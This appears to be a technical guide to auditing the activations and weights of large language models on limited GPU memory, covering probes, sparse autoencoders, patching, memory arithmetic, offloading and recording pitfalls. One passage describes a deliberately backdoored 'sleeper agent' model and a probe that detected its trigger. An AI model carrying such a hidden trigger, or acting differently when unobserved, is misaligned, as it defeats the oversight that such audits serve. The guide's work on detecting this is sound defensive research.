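# Auditing the internals of large vision and language models with limited memory

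## What an internal audit measures and where the memory goes

An internal audit examines a neural network's activations, weights or gradients to support a claim about what the network represents or how it behaves. Weights are the numbers learned during training. Activations are the vectors the network computes at each layer as it turns an input into an output. Gradients measure how sensitive a chosen output is to small changes in a weight or activation. A behavioural test examines only inputs and outputs, and it can miss a behaviour whose rare trigger is absent from the test prompts.

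Auditing a model's internals takes memory. Several organisations publish the weights of models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and a model of that size does not fit on the single graphics card (GPU) that many auditors own. These auditors therefore reduce the audit by moving the weights through the card a piece at a time, storing them with fewer bits, recording only some layers, or examining a smaller model. In this report, the full model is the one the auditor makes a claim about, at the precision and in the configuration that the claim concerns. A reduced audit measures less than the full model, or an altered version of it, to save memory.

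### The transformer

Most large language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and patches in an image, and turns each token into a vector of fixed length *d*, the model's width. Every layer adds its output to each token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and adds up their values in proportion to the match. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token separately: it multiplies the vector up to a greater length, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies it back down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the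 Inside*, write the two steps for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out the rescaling that real models apply before each part:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

After any layer, the residual stream equals the original token vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. It is the natural place to record because this one vector per token is the only input to later layers. A later layer can cancel what an earlier one added, so a recording at layer 60 may miss something that was clear at layer 12.

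All the arithmetic uses Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, as the example. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its configuration: 80 layers, a width of 8,192, an MLP length of 28,672, 64 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Each head uses vectors of length 128.

### Four instruments

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that an auditor trains to read a property from activations. For an activation h it computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where the auditor fits W and b to labelled examples and g turns the raw score into a prediction. High accuracy on fresh examples shows that the property is decodable at that layer, unless the probe is flexible enough to fit anything. To check for this, auditors train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy. Probes can take very little computation. Barez and colleagues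 describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) examined a "sleeper agent", a model with a deliberately planted backdoor that makes it behave harmfully when a trigger appears. They took the mean activation after a "yes" to questions such as whether the assistant was doing something dangerous, subtracted the mean after a "no", and projected new activations onto the difference. The resulting score separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one. The examples used to compute the difference contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

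A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer vector z that is mostly zeros, and its decoder D rebuilds h from z as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, ideally stands for one recognisable concept. Training usually minimises ‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance. A person or another language model then names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of the features may almost never fire. The rebuilt activation always loses part of the original, so auditors put it back into the model and measure how much worse the model's predictions get.

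Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run. The auditor picks two prompts that differ in the property being studied, runs the model on the first, and copies one component's activation into the run on the second, which then continues as usual. The effect is M(normal run) − M(patched run), where M is a single number taken from the output, such as the difference between the scores of two candidate answers. A large effect is direct evidence that the component matters to this output. Each component tested requires an extra forward pass, meaning one more run from input to output.

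Gradient attribution estimates those effects together instead of measuring them one at a time. It multiplies the gradient of M with respect to an activation by the difference between that activation in the two runs:

effect ≈ (∂M/∂h) · (h in one run − h in the other)

Attribution patching gets the activations from two forward passes and every gradient from one backward pass, which runs from the output back to the input. Edge attribution patching uses these to score all the connections between a model's components, whereas exact patching would need a forward pass for each one. The estimate assumes the network responds linearly near the current activation, so it can be badly wrong where the response is nonlinear. It works best for drawing up a shortlist, which the auditor then checks with exact patching.

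### Five kinds of claim

With these instruments an auditor may claim that a property is present in the model, is absent, occurs at a given rate, sits at a given place, or causes an output. Evidence for one of these claims seldom supports another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability evidence by Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which rises from associations to the effects of interventions and then to counterfactuals about a single case. In the paper's worked example, if activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request, the auditor may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the auditor may claim that effect for the conditions tested, but not for new ways of tricking the model.

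Reducing the audit adds a further gap between evidence and claim, and its size depends on the kind of claim.

Limited memory interferes least with showing that a property is present in a model. A probe needs to beat its controls at only one layer, so an auditor of an 80-layer model can leave the other 79 unrecorded. The risk comes from testing an altered model. An auditor who finds a property in a compressed copy must still show that the full model has it.

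Probing gives much weaker evidence that a property is absent than that it is present. A probe may fail because the property is missing, because the probe is too simple, or because the auditor looked at the wrong layer or token. Barez and colleagues therefore consider it inappropriate to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a property is "not encoded". Saving memory adds more possible reasons for failure, since the property could have been in a skipped layer, a discarded token, or the digits that rounding removed from a weight. Unfortunately, people want safety audits to establish absence, for example that "the model contains no hidden backdoor".

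A rate is the share of inputs that pass some threshold, such as the share of conversations that a probe flags. Another example is what Barez and colleagues call behavioural coverage, the share of inputs on which an intervention has at least a minimum effect. Small shifts can change a rate without affecting a claim of presence. Suppose that storing the weights with fewer bits raises every probe score by the same small amount. The order of the inputs stays the same, and so does the AUROC, but the number of inputs above the threshold changes. Rates also become less precise with fewer examples. Ten hits in 1,000 inputs give a rate of 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

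Auditors locate a property in a model by comparing layers, so skipping layers makes the location less precise. An auditor who records every tenth layer can at best say that a property becomes readable somewhere within a stretch of ten. Even recording every layer does not settle where the property is. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that representations in language models may span several layers, and findings that single attention heads, like single neurons, respond to several unrelated things. Joshi and colleagues add that when removing a set of components changes a behaviour, that set is not necessarily the only possible location.

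To test a causal claim, the auditor needs the model itself, because a patch affects the output only if every later layer runs. Training a probe or an SAE requires only saved activations, so the auditor can unload the model from the GPU after saving them. Auditors usually test whether a mechanism is necessary (the behaviour suffers when they remove it) and whether it is sufficient (the behaviour survives when they overwrite everything else). Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit, a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour, typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in that behaviour, and redundant pathways often carry some of the rest. A compressed or smaller model may divide the work between its pathways differently, and the same patch would then have a different effect.

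### The memory budget

Five items compete for memory. In all the figures 1 GB is a billion bytes.

**Weights.** A model with P parameters at b bits each takes P × b / 8 bytes. P can be checked by adding up the matrix sizes in the model's configuration. In each layer of Llama 3.1 70B, the query and output matrices each have 8,192 × 8,192 entries, the key and value matrices 8,192 × 1,024, and the three MLP matrices 8,192 × 28,672. Each layer therefore has 856 million parameters, 82% of them in the MLP. The 80 layers hold 68.5 billion, and the two tables that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors back into token scores add 2.1 billion. The total of 70.55 billion agrees with the 70.6 billion on the model page of mlx-community's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B bf16*, a converted copy of Meta's release. The weights therefore take 141 GB at 16 bits, 71 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. (Harvard Edge's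 *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) gives 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits, using 70 billion parameters.) Files with fewer bits are somewhat larger than the formula predicts, because they also store scale factors that convert the small integers back to the original range. One 16-bit factor for every 128 weights would add 1.1 GB.

**The key-value cache.** A model that generates text needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, and the software keeps them in a cache so as not to compute them again. For each token this takes

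2 × layers × key-value heads × head length × bytes per number

which for the example is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 0.33 MB. A single text of 131,072 tokens, the longest that the model accepts, takes 42.9 GB. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing*, a storage vendor's guide, has the same figure per token and quotes 40 GB for the long text, which is the same quantity in binary units. It also warns against dropping one of the two factors of 2 (one stands for keys and values, the other for two bytes per number). The opposite mistake is easy to make with a table such as the one in *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026), which lists the 64 attention heads and omits the 8 key-value heads. Putting 64 into the formula gives a cache eight times too large. Eight query heads share each set of keys and values in this model, an arrangement (grouped-query attention) that Meta's engineers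 chose partly to shrink the cache. Auditors who feed finished text through the model once, without generating anything, can switch the cache off.

**Recorded activations.** These take

tokens × layers × vector length × bytes per number

for each kind of vector that the auditor saves. One token's residual stream at one layer of the example is 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, about 16 KB. Over all 80 layers it is 1.31 MB, exactly four times the token's share of the cache. A million tokens, roughly the length of several long novels, take 16.4 GB at one layer and 1.31 TB at all of them. The inner vectors of the MLP are 3.5 times as long as the residual stream and cost 3.5 times as much. Attention patterns are worse, since they grow with the square of the text: 64 heads, each with a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of weights, fill 2.1 GB for one text at one layer, and 172 GB over 80 layers. None of this has to stay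 on the GPU. The software can copy each layer's vectors to ordinary memory or to disk as soon as they exist, and the shortage then moves there.

**Saved tensors for gradients.** A backward pass reuses intermediate results of the forward pass, so the software has to hold on to them until it is done. Their size is about

tokens × layers × c × width × bytes per number

where c is the number of width-sized vectors that each layer keeps for each token. The value of c depends on the software. In a Llama layer, four vectors of the MLP's inner length count for 14 widths and the rest of the layer for around 6, so 20 is a reasonable figure if the software throws nothing away. That gives 26 MB per token, and 107 GB for a text of 4,096 tokens. Recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass brings the figure down a long way, at the cost of time. Gradients with respect to the weights themselves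 would need a second copy of the weights' memory on top, and an auditor who wants only gradients of activations should tell the software not to compute them.

The memory an audit needs depends on the instrument. A linear probe for one yes-or-no property has 8,193 parameters and takes almost no memory. Patching needs the activations of the other run, which take 131 MB for a 100-token prompt at all layers. An SAE whose dictionary is e times the model's width d has 2 × e × d² parameters in its encoder and decoder. Barez and colleagues report that e is typically between 4 and 8 for a model's middle layers. At 8, the dictionary has 65,536 features and the SAE has 1.07 billion parameters, which take 2.1 GB at 16 bits. One SAE for each of the 80 layers would take 172 GB, more than the model itself. Training an SAE takes several times as much memory as using one.

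These items add up to the minimum memory needed, and actual use can be much higher. In a Hugging Face forum post, *Llama 3.1 8b Instruct*, a user added up weights and cache for the 8-billion-parameter version of the example model and expected to need about 32 GB at the full 128,000 tokens. The user reports that the program ran out of memory on an 80 GB card at about 60,000 tokens. The size of the vocabulary is a plausible explanation, though one post is weak evidence. Scores for 128,000 possible next tokens at each of 60,000 positions take up 15 GB at 16 bits, and another 31 GB if the software also converts them to 32 bits. Adding 16 GB of weights and 8 GB of cache brings the total to 70 GB, before any working space for attention. An auditor who needs only activations can skip the final scoring step.

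### What binds on a given machine

The binding item is the first to exceed the available memory. For the 70B example, it depends on the hardware, as the table shows. The eight-GPU node, with 80 GB per GPU, corresponds to the servers on which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model.

| Hardware | Weights | Memory left | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 24 GB card | 35 GB even at 4 bits | none | Weights |
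| One 80 GB card, 16 bits | 141 GB | none | Weights |
| One 80 GB card, 8 bits | 71 GB | 9 GB | Saved tensors beyond about 360 tokens; cache beyond about 29,000 |
| One 80 GB card, 4 bits | 35 GB | 45 GB | Saved tensors beyond about 1,700 tokens |
| Eight 80 GB cards, 16 bits | 141 GB | 499 GB | Saved tensors beyond about 19,000 tokens; recordings of all layers beyond about 380,000 |

The weights are too large for the 24 GB card at every common precision. They would fit only at 2.7 bits each, with no room for anything else. But a single layer at 16 bits takes 1.7 GB, so a small card can still run the model if the software loads the layers one at a time.

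Auditors are most tempted to lower a model's precision when they have an 80 GB card. At 8 bits, the card can hold the model, a linear probe and, if little else is running, SAEs for up to four layers. Gradients on anything longer than a few paragraphs fit only if the software recomputes intermediate results. Going down to 4 bits frees enough memory for a cache of the model's full context. But each reduction in precision changes the values the auditor is measuring, which weakens the evidence for any claim about the 16-bit model.

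An eight-GPU node holds the unaltered model at about 18 GB per GPU, which leaves plenty of memory for most work with probes and patches. Recordings of a million tokens at all layers, however, take up twice the node's total memory. They have to go to disk, so the main limit is how many terabytes of storage the auditor has.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a dense model such as Llama, every token passes through all the weights in every layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single large MLP in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of generation speed, compares one such model, DeepSeek-V3, with two Llama models. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, and each expert has an inner length of 2,048, so one expert holds 44 million parameters. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts,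 from which the router chooses eight for each token, plus one more that every token uses. At 16 bits per parameter, the eight chosen experts in each layer take 0.7 GB, and all 256 take 22.5 GB.

The software must keep every expert available, not just the eight used for one token, although it may hold the idle ones in slower memory. The router chooses experts at each layer from the activations that arrive there, so nobody knows which experts a text requires until the model has run up to that point. Different tokens also use different experts. If the router spread its choices evenly, each expert would have a 31 in 32 chance of being unused for a given token, and after 100 tokens the model would have used about 96% of the experts in the layer. Real routers are less even, so some experts go unused for longer.

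Computation per token is therefore a poor guide to memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token but stores 671 billion. At 8 bits, the precision in which DeepSeek released it, the weights take 671 GB, more than a node of eight 80 GB cards can hold. Its recordings are no larger than those of a dense model with the same width and depth. They take 0.87 MB per token over all layers, a third less than those of Llama 3.1 70B. Deleting the experts that the model seldom uses on a sample of ordinary text would save memory, but it is risky for any claim that something is absent from the model, because the router may send a rare trigger to a rarely used expert.

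### The order of decisions

The auditor starts with the claim, because it determines which losses are acceptable. The auditor then specifies the full model, including its precision, before identifying what pushes memory use over the limit, choosing the mildest reduction that solves the problem, and testing the result.

An auditor with one 80 GB card might want to show that Llama 3.1 70B encodes whether a request is harmful, which is a claim of presence. If the provider serves the model at 16 bits, the 16-bit version is the full model, and its 141 GB of weights do not fit on the card. Storage for the recordings is not a problem, since one vector per prompt at every layer takes only 13 GB of disk for 10,000 prompts. The auditor can move the 16-bit weights through the card layer by layer. This leaves the stored weights unchanged, so it is milder than rounding them to 8 bits, and its only serious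 drawback is the extra time it takes. If the provider serves an 8-bit version, that version is the full model, and its weights fit on the card, so the auditor has nothing to reduce.

The choice is harder if the claim is a rate over 100,000 long conversations. Moving the weights back and forth might take longer than the auditor has, which makes an 8-bit copy of a 16-bit model the practical option, even though a rate is sensitive to small shifts in the scores. The auditor can measure the copy's effect on a paired sample by running a few hundred of the conversations through both versions, using the slow method for the 16-bit one. Two runs of the same full model also differ slightly, because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order. This difference is the noise floor. If the two versions differ by no more than that, the copy is accurate enough for this claim. Otherwise, the auditor has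 to correct the rate, widen its margin of error, or go back to a milder reduction.

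## Running the whole model on too little hardware

The least invasive way to save memory is to leave the weights unchanged and alter only where they are stored and when they are loaded onto the GPU. An auditor can stream the layers through one GPU, split them across several, or send the experiment to a machine that already holds the model. All of these compute the same function as the full model, so the recorded activations should differ from the full model's by no more than the noise floor. A larger difference means that something went wrong in the recording, and several common mistakes produce files that look normal.

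### Streaming one layer at a time

Each layer needs only the vectors that the previous one produced, so the software can hold one layer in memory at a time. It turns all the texts into token vectors, loads layer 1, passes every vector through it and saves the results. It then deletes layer 1 from memory, loads layer 2 and repeats this up to the last layer the auditor wants. Attention requires each text to go through a layer whole, but different texts can go through in separate groups.

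For Llama 3.1 70B, each layer takes 1.7 GB at 16 bits, and the vectors of 100,000 tokens take 1.6 GB. The keys and values add 0.4 GB, which the software can discard before the next layer. If it processes the texts a few thousand tokens at a time, the inner vectors of the MLP stay small, and everything fits easily on a 24 GB card. Reading all 141 GB of weights once from a disk that delivers 5 GB per second takes about 28 seconds. The vectors saved after each layer are the residual stream, so an auditor who keeps them has a complete recording of it without extra computation. For all 80 layers, the recording takes 131 GB of disk space.

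The next layer can load while the current one computes. *On-device Semantic Selection Made Low Latency and Memory Efficient with Monolithic Forwarding* (2025) describes a version with two memory buffers: when layer *i* is finished, the software fills its buffer with layer *i* + 2. For the 70B example, the two buffers take 3.4 GB. The paper claims that this hides the loading time completely, but it does so only if computing a layer takes longer than loading one. Otherwise, according to *ChunkFlow* (2026), which applies the same technique to image-generating transformers, the GPU has to wait for the weights at every layer.

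The number of tokens that share each load decides which of these happens. Passing one token through a layer takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and a 16-bit parameter is two bytes long, so loading and computing take equally long when

tokens = operations per second / bytes loaded per second

A card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second and reads 5 GB per second spends equal time computing and reading at 20,000 tokens. With 100,000 tokens, the computation takes about 137 seconds, and the 28 seconds of reading happen while it runs. With a single prompt of 100 tokens, the computation takes a fraction of a second, but the auditor still waits 28 seconds for the reading. Auditors should therefore run prompts in the largest batches that fit in memory.

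This makes streaming more practical for large jobs than it seems. Suppose an auditor wants to measure a rate across 100,000 finished conversations of 2,000 tokens each. On the same card, the computation takes about 78 hours whether or not the weights fit in the card's memory. An 8-bit copy of the weights would save little time unless the software also did its arithmetic in 8 bits.

Auditors can also compute gradients this way. The software saves each layer's input during the forward pass, then reloads the layers in reverse order and recomputes each one's intermediate results as needed. For a text of 4,096 tokens, this reduces the saved tensors held at one time from 107 GB to about 1.3 GB, but the software has to read all the weights a second time. Auditors usually have to write this loop themselves.

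### Finished text and generated text

Streaming works well for processing existing text but very badly for generating new text. *FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) divides a language model's work into two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once and fills the key-value cache. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, with each token depending on the ones before it. Every decode step needs all 80 layers again, so streaming the example model from disk takes 28 seconds per token. An answer of 500 tokens would take almost four hours.

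Answering many prompts together spreads the time spent loading layers across all of them. Older offloading software finished one group of prompts before starting the next, so it reloaded every layer for every token of every group. Sheng and colleagues' FlexGen keeps a layer on the GPU while many groups pass through it, and moves their activations and caches in and out instead. The activations and caches accumulate until memory is full, so FlexGen processes the groups in blocks of limited size. Sheng and colleagues prove that this schedule moves at most twice as much data as the best possible one.

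FlexGen ran OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, on a 16 GB GPU with 208 GB of ordinary memory and a disk that reads about 2 GB per second. With prompts of 512 tokens, it generated 0.69 tokens per second, against 0.01 for each of two existing systems, Hugging Face Accelerate and DeepSpeed. It reached this speed by processing 256 prompts together, which took about 12,000 seconds in total. The GPU was busy 82% of the time in prefill but only 13% in decode, because each time a layer was loaded, it processed 131,072 tokens in prefill and only 256 in decode.

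Sheng and colleagues also report 1.12 tokens per second with the weights and cache compressed to 4 bits. An auditor who uses FlexGen to avoid altering the model has to leave off this compression and another option that skips most of the stored values in attention.

Faster hardware reduces the slowdown from keeping weights outside GPU memory, but doesn't eliminate it. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers two models too large for the GPU memory of a GH200, a chip whose processor and GPU are connected by a much faster link than an ordinary card slot. With some of the weights in the processor's memory, generation took 7 to 19 times as long as the trend for models that fit would predict, and used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token. The models' capability changed far less than their time and energy use, as expected when the weights are the same.

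The best arrangement is to generate the answers elsewhere and stream the finished conversations. The answers have to come from the full model, because another model may write things the full model never would. The auditor should also save the token IDs as well as the text, since tokenizing the text again can give a slightly different sequence.

### Offloading software

Hugging Face's Accelerate library does basic offloading without any special code. According to Hugging Face's *Handling big models*, its automatic setting fills the GPU first, then ordinary memory, then the disk. It moves each offloaded layer's weights onto the GPU just before that layer runs and removes them afterwards. It loads nothing in advance, so the GPU is idle during every transfer. Each call to the model moves all the offloaded weights again, so putting as many tokens as possible into each call reduces the number of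 transfers. Most of the computation runs with gradients switched off, which rules out gradient attribution in this mode.

Accelerate's loader also does not compare the weight file with the model, so a missing or misnamed weight can go unnoticed. Before recording anything, an auditor can list the weight names in both and confirm that they match.

Newer systems mainly try to keep the GPU from waiting. *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs* (2026) stores the weights in pinned memory, which the operating system may not move, so that the GPU can copy from it directly while it computes. Running a model does not change its weights, so the software overwrites the GPU's temporary copy instead of sending it back. The tests ran at 16 bits on a consumer card with 32 GiB of memory, in a computer with another 128 GiB. Together these come to 172 GB, so the 70B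 example would just fit without using the disk. *DAK* (2026) has the GPU read weights directly from ordinary memory as it needs them, and presents this as better than loading whole layers in advance.

Some systems also run part of the model on the CPU to avoid moving those weights to the GPU. The CPU uses different arithmetic routines from the GPU, so the results differ slightly in rounding. An auditor who wants to compare two runs should keep each layer on the same device in both.

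### Splitting the model over several GPUs

Four 48 GB GPUs can hold the 70B example's 141 GB of weights, with 51 GB to spare. One of the two common ways to split a model between them is pipeline parallelism, described in vLLM's guide to its inference server. Each GPU holds a run of consecutive layers and sends its output vectors to the next GPU. Recording is simple because each layer's vectors are complete on the GPU that computes them. Accelerate also splits models this way, but only one of its GPUs works at a time.

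Tensor parallelism divides every matrix among all the GPUs, which makes generation faster but recording harder. With the example model on eight GPUs, each GPU computes 3,584 of the 28,672 inner numbers of an MLP. It then projects its share back down to a full-length vector of 8,192 numbers, which contains only that GPU's contribution. The GPUs add up all eight vectors, an operation called an all-reduce, and add the sum to the residual stream.

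The auditor can safely record the residual stream after this sum, when every GPU holds the same complete vector, and needs to save it from only one of them. A recording from just before the sum has the right shape but the wrong values, and a probe trained on it may still work moderately well. Inner MLP vectors need more care because no GPU ever holds a complete one, so the auditor has to join the eight pieces in the right order.

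Some layouts also divide the tokens among processors. In an example in AWS's documentation for its Trainium chips, each of eight processors holds complete vectors for only an eighth of the tokens until a later step gathers them. Recording from only one processor before that step therefore misses seven eighths of the text.

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) presents a recording system for tensor-parallel models. The system computes a logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at earlier layers to show which token scores highest at each layer. It records every layer while the model generates and leaves the scoring until the end, which saves a lot of memory because the scores for 128,000 possible tokens take almost 16 times as much space as the vector they come from. Recording one kind of vector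 at all 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B for 1,500 tokens takes 1.97 GB, which agrees with the formula for recorded activations. The system generated about 20 tokens per second on four 48 GB cards.

The largest reported gains are 7 times less activation memory and 41 times the speed of an existing tool. The speed comparison covers only Llama 3.1 8B, where 500 tokens took 20 seconds instead of 833. The existing tool reruns the model for each layer it examines, and the 8B model has 32 layers, so most of the speedup probably comes from avoiding those reruns. An auditor who already records all layers in one pass should expect a much smaller speedup.

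The paper also shows signs of careless reporting. One table still has a note to replace dummy values with measured results, the same 1,500-token run is listed as taking 61 seconds in one place and 75 in another, and a third table lists layers 35 and 62 of a model that has only 32. No table supports the sevenfold memory saving. Desai and colleagues also calculate probabilities over only the few highest-scoring tokens, so these add up to 100% even where the layer's scores don't clearly favor any token. Their design is sound and worth copying, but an auditor should measure the savings again before planning around them.

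### Inference servers with recording added

An inference server is software that runs a model efficiently for many users at once. Servers are much faster than ordinary research code, but they gain this speed by rearranging the inputs, which makes it harder to tell which vector belongs to which token.

*Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows how fast a server can record activations with enough hardware. Goodfire wanted to train an SAE on Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, and needed one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens. This would have taken 347 days at 100 tokens per second. Its engineers modified SGLang, an open-source server, and recorded 14,000 tokens per second on a node of eight GPUs. Ten nodes finished the job in six hours. The compressed activations took up about 33 TB,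 or 11 KB per token.

The engineers used only prefill, because the answers already existed and the server could process them as finished text. This let them leave out support for a speed-up that mainly helps decode and interferes with recording. To avoid delaying the model, the software first copies each batch of vectors to a reserved area of GPU memory. A separate program then moves them to pinned memory, and another compresses them, sorts them by text and writes them to disk. When recording one layer, each node has to write only about 150 MB per second. Recording 60 layers would raise that to more than 9 GB per second, too much for most single disks.

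Auditors no longer have to modify a server themselves. vLLM has had its own system for extracting activations since version 0.18.0, which Schmitt-Ulms describes in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*. vLLM's developers built the system mainly to help train small draft models that speed up generation. Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in for the same server, is meant for probes and for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The auditor lists layers in the request and gets the residual stream at those layers back with the answer. Different requests in one batch can use different instruments. The plug-in reaches only the residual stream, so anything else requires changes to its code.

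vLLM-Lens's developers compared it with three alternatives on a single GPU. Each tool generated answers to 1,000 prompts with a 30-billion-parameter model and recorded one layer for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8 times faster than Hugging Face's standard library, 11 times faster than the vLLM version of another tool, NNsight, and 45 times faster than TransformerLens, a popular research library. Recording made the server only about 20% slower than without the plug-in.

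The developers caution that they ran the comparison on the cluster for which they had tuned their own tool. In a provisional test, a forthcoming version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens's speed on one GPU but was 1.9 times slower on four. The developers add that the task involved generating text, which vLLM does best, so vLLM-Lens's advantage may be smaller on existing text.

They then timed a full evaluation of three lie-detection probes on 371 dialogues, using larger models on nodes of four H100 GPUs each. A 27-billion-parameter model took 1 minute 58 seconds on one node. DeepSeek V3.2 (671 billion parameters) took 3 minutes 22 seconds on four nodes, and Kimi K2.5 (a trillion) took 4 minutes 26 seconds, also on four. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 2 TB, more than sixteen of these GPUs can hold, so the Kimi run must have used lower-precision weights. That is acceptable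 if the audit's claim is about the model at that precision.

### Sending the experiment to a shared model

An auditor without suitable hardware can use a model hosted by someone else. Ordinary commercial services return only the model's answers, but an internal audit requires running code between the model's layers. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents two tools for this purpose, a programming library called NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service in the United States that runs NNsight experiments.

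The user writes an experiment as normal code in PyTorch, the most widely used library for neural networks. Before running the code, NNsight turns it into an intervention graph, a list of operations with connections to the model. Connections called getters take values out of the model, and those called setters put new values back in. A setter is not allowed to change anything that its own inputs depend on, because that would make the computation circular. In one example, the user sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to a fixed value, and the model completes "The truth is the" with "lie".

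NNsight sends the graph to the server as a text file. If the server has split the model over several GPUs, each GPU receives the whole graph and runs it alongside its own share of the weights. The server returns only the values the user marked for saving. The graph can also specify gradients to compute. Because the graph contains a limited set of known operations and cannot permanently change the model, several users can safely share one copy of the model.

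Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples, using models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Remote use added a roughly constant communication delay regardless of model size, but saved the time needed to load the weights. In their tests, NDIF was faster than the user's own node for models of 3 billion parameters or more. This advantage is smaller for users who load a model once and work with it all day.

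Downloading the data can take much longer than running the experiment. At 60 MB per second, the speed in one test, the 131 GB recording of 100,000 tokens at all layers would take 36 minutes to download. It is usually better to run the analysis on the server and download only the results. For 10,000 prompts, one vector per layer takes up 13 GB, while the scores from a probe at each layer take up less than 2 MB.

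A pilot in Germany had this problem and several others. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *eDIF*, set up a European version of NDIF on eight 48 GB cards and gave 16 researchers access in May and June 2025. Users rated it well, though few sent feedback, and about half estimated that it saved them 10 to 30% of their time. They also reported downloads of up to 30 minutes, interrupted runs and occasional freezes. Models spread over several GPUs sometimes crashed. Two models could not share a GPU, so GPT-2, whose weights take a quarter of a gigabyte, occupied an entire 48 GB card. An 8-billion-parameter model on two cards and a 70-billion-parameter model on five filled the other seven.

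NDIF offers a broader range of models. In April 2026 its site listed four: Llama 3.1 405B, gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF also deploys other open models on request, including checkpoints saved partway through training. A separate page mentions several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and links to a status page for the current list. Access keys are free, and the models run on a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

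Remote execution has three limits that matter for audits. NDIF has no closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, although its designers think companies could offer such access without giving away their weights. The host sees the prompts and the experiment, which may be unacceptable if they contain private conversations or reveal what the auditor is looking for. The host also chooses the precision at which it loads the model, so the auditor has to find out that precision before claiming to have audited the full model.

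### Errors that leave a normal-looking recording

Unlike most software errors, the ones below do not stop the program, and the files they produce have plausible sizes and values. A quick test can detect each one, and the auditor should repeat these tests after every software update.

Partial vectors come from recording on one GPU before all the GPUs have added up their results. To detect them, the auditor streams one short text through a single GPU and compares the new recording with the original at every layer. A quicker check for the last layer is to apply the model's final scoring step to the recorded vectors and see whether the token scores match the server's.

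Servers merge the tokens of unrelated requests into one long sequence. Goodfire's software has to split this sequence again, and a split in the wrong place assigns one text's vectors to another. Comparing the first vector of each text can reveal this mistake. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a text's first vector depends on no other token. If all the texts begin with the same start marker, their first vectors should be identical at each layer, up to the noise floor. If one differs by more than that, either the split was wrong or attention leaked from one text into the next.

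Misaligned tokens are usually off by one or two places, because the software added a start marker, padding or hidden chat formatting. To find the shift, the auditor also records the input to the first layer. In Llama models, each token's input vector is its row in the model's token table, so looking up the vector there should give the saved token. Some models rescale the vectors first, and the auditor has to do the same before comparing them. Running the model remotely can also change the shape of the output. One NNsight user found that the same code returned an array with dimensions for texts, tokens and numbers on a local machine, but the array from the server had no dimension for texts. Taking the first entry therefore selects a whole text locally but a single token remotely.

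Servers sometimes split a long prompt into chunks and process them separately. If the recording software counts from zero in each chunk, it gives several tokens the same position and may keep only the last of them. The auditor should check that the positions in every text run from zero to the end without gaps or repeats. Gaps can also appear when a server reuses the keys and values stored for the beginning of an earlier prompt, because it computes no activations for that part. Turning this feature off during recording prevents these gaps.

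### Comparison of the methods

The speeds in the table come from different models and tasks, so they show only the rough scale. The streaming speed is calculated for a card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second.

| Method | Hardware | Speed | Gradients | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming | One 24 GB card and 141 GB of memory or disk, for the 70B example | About 700 tokens per second on finished text; 28 seconds per step when generating from disk | Possible with custom code; not with Accelerate's offloading | Everything stays with the auditor |
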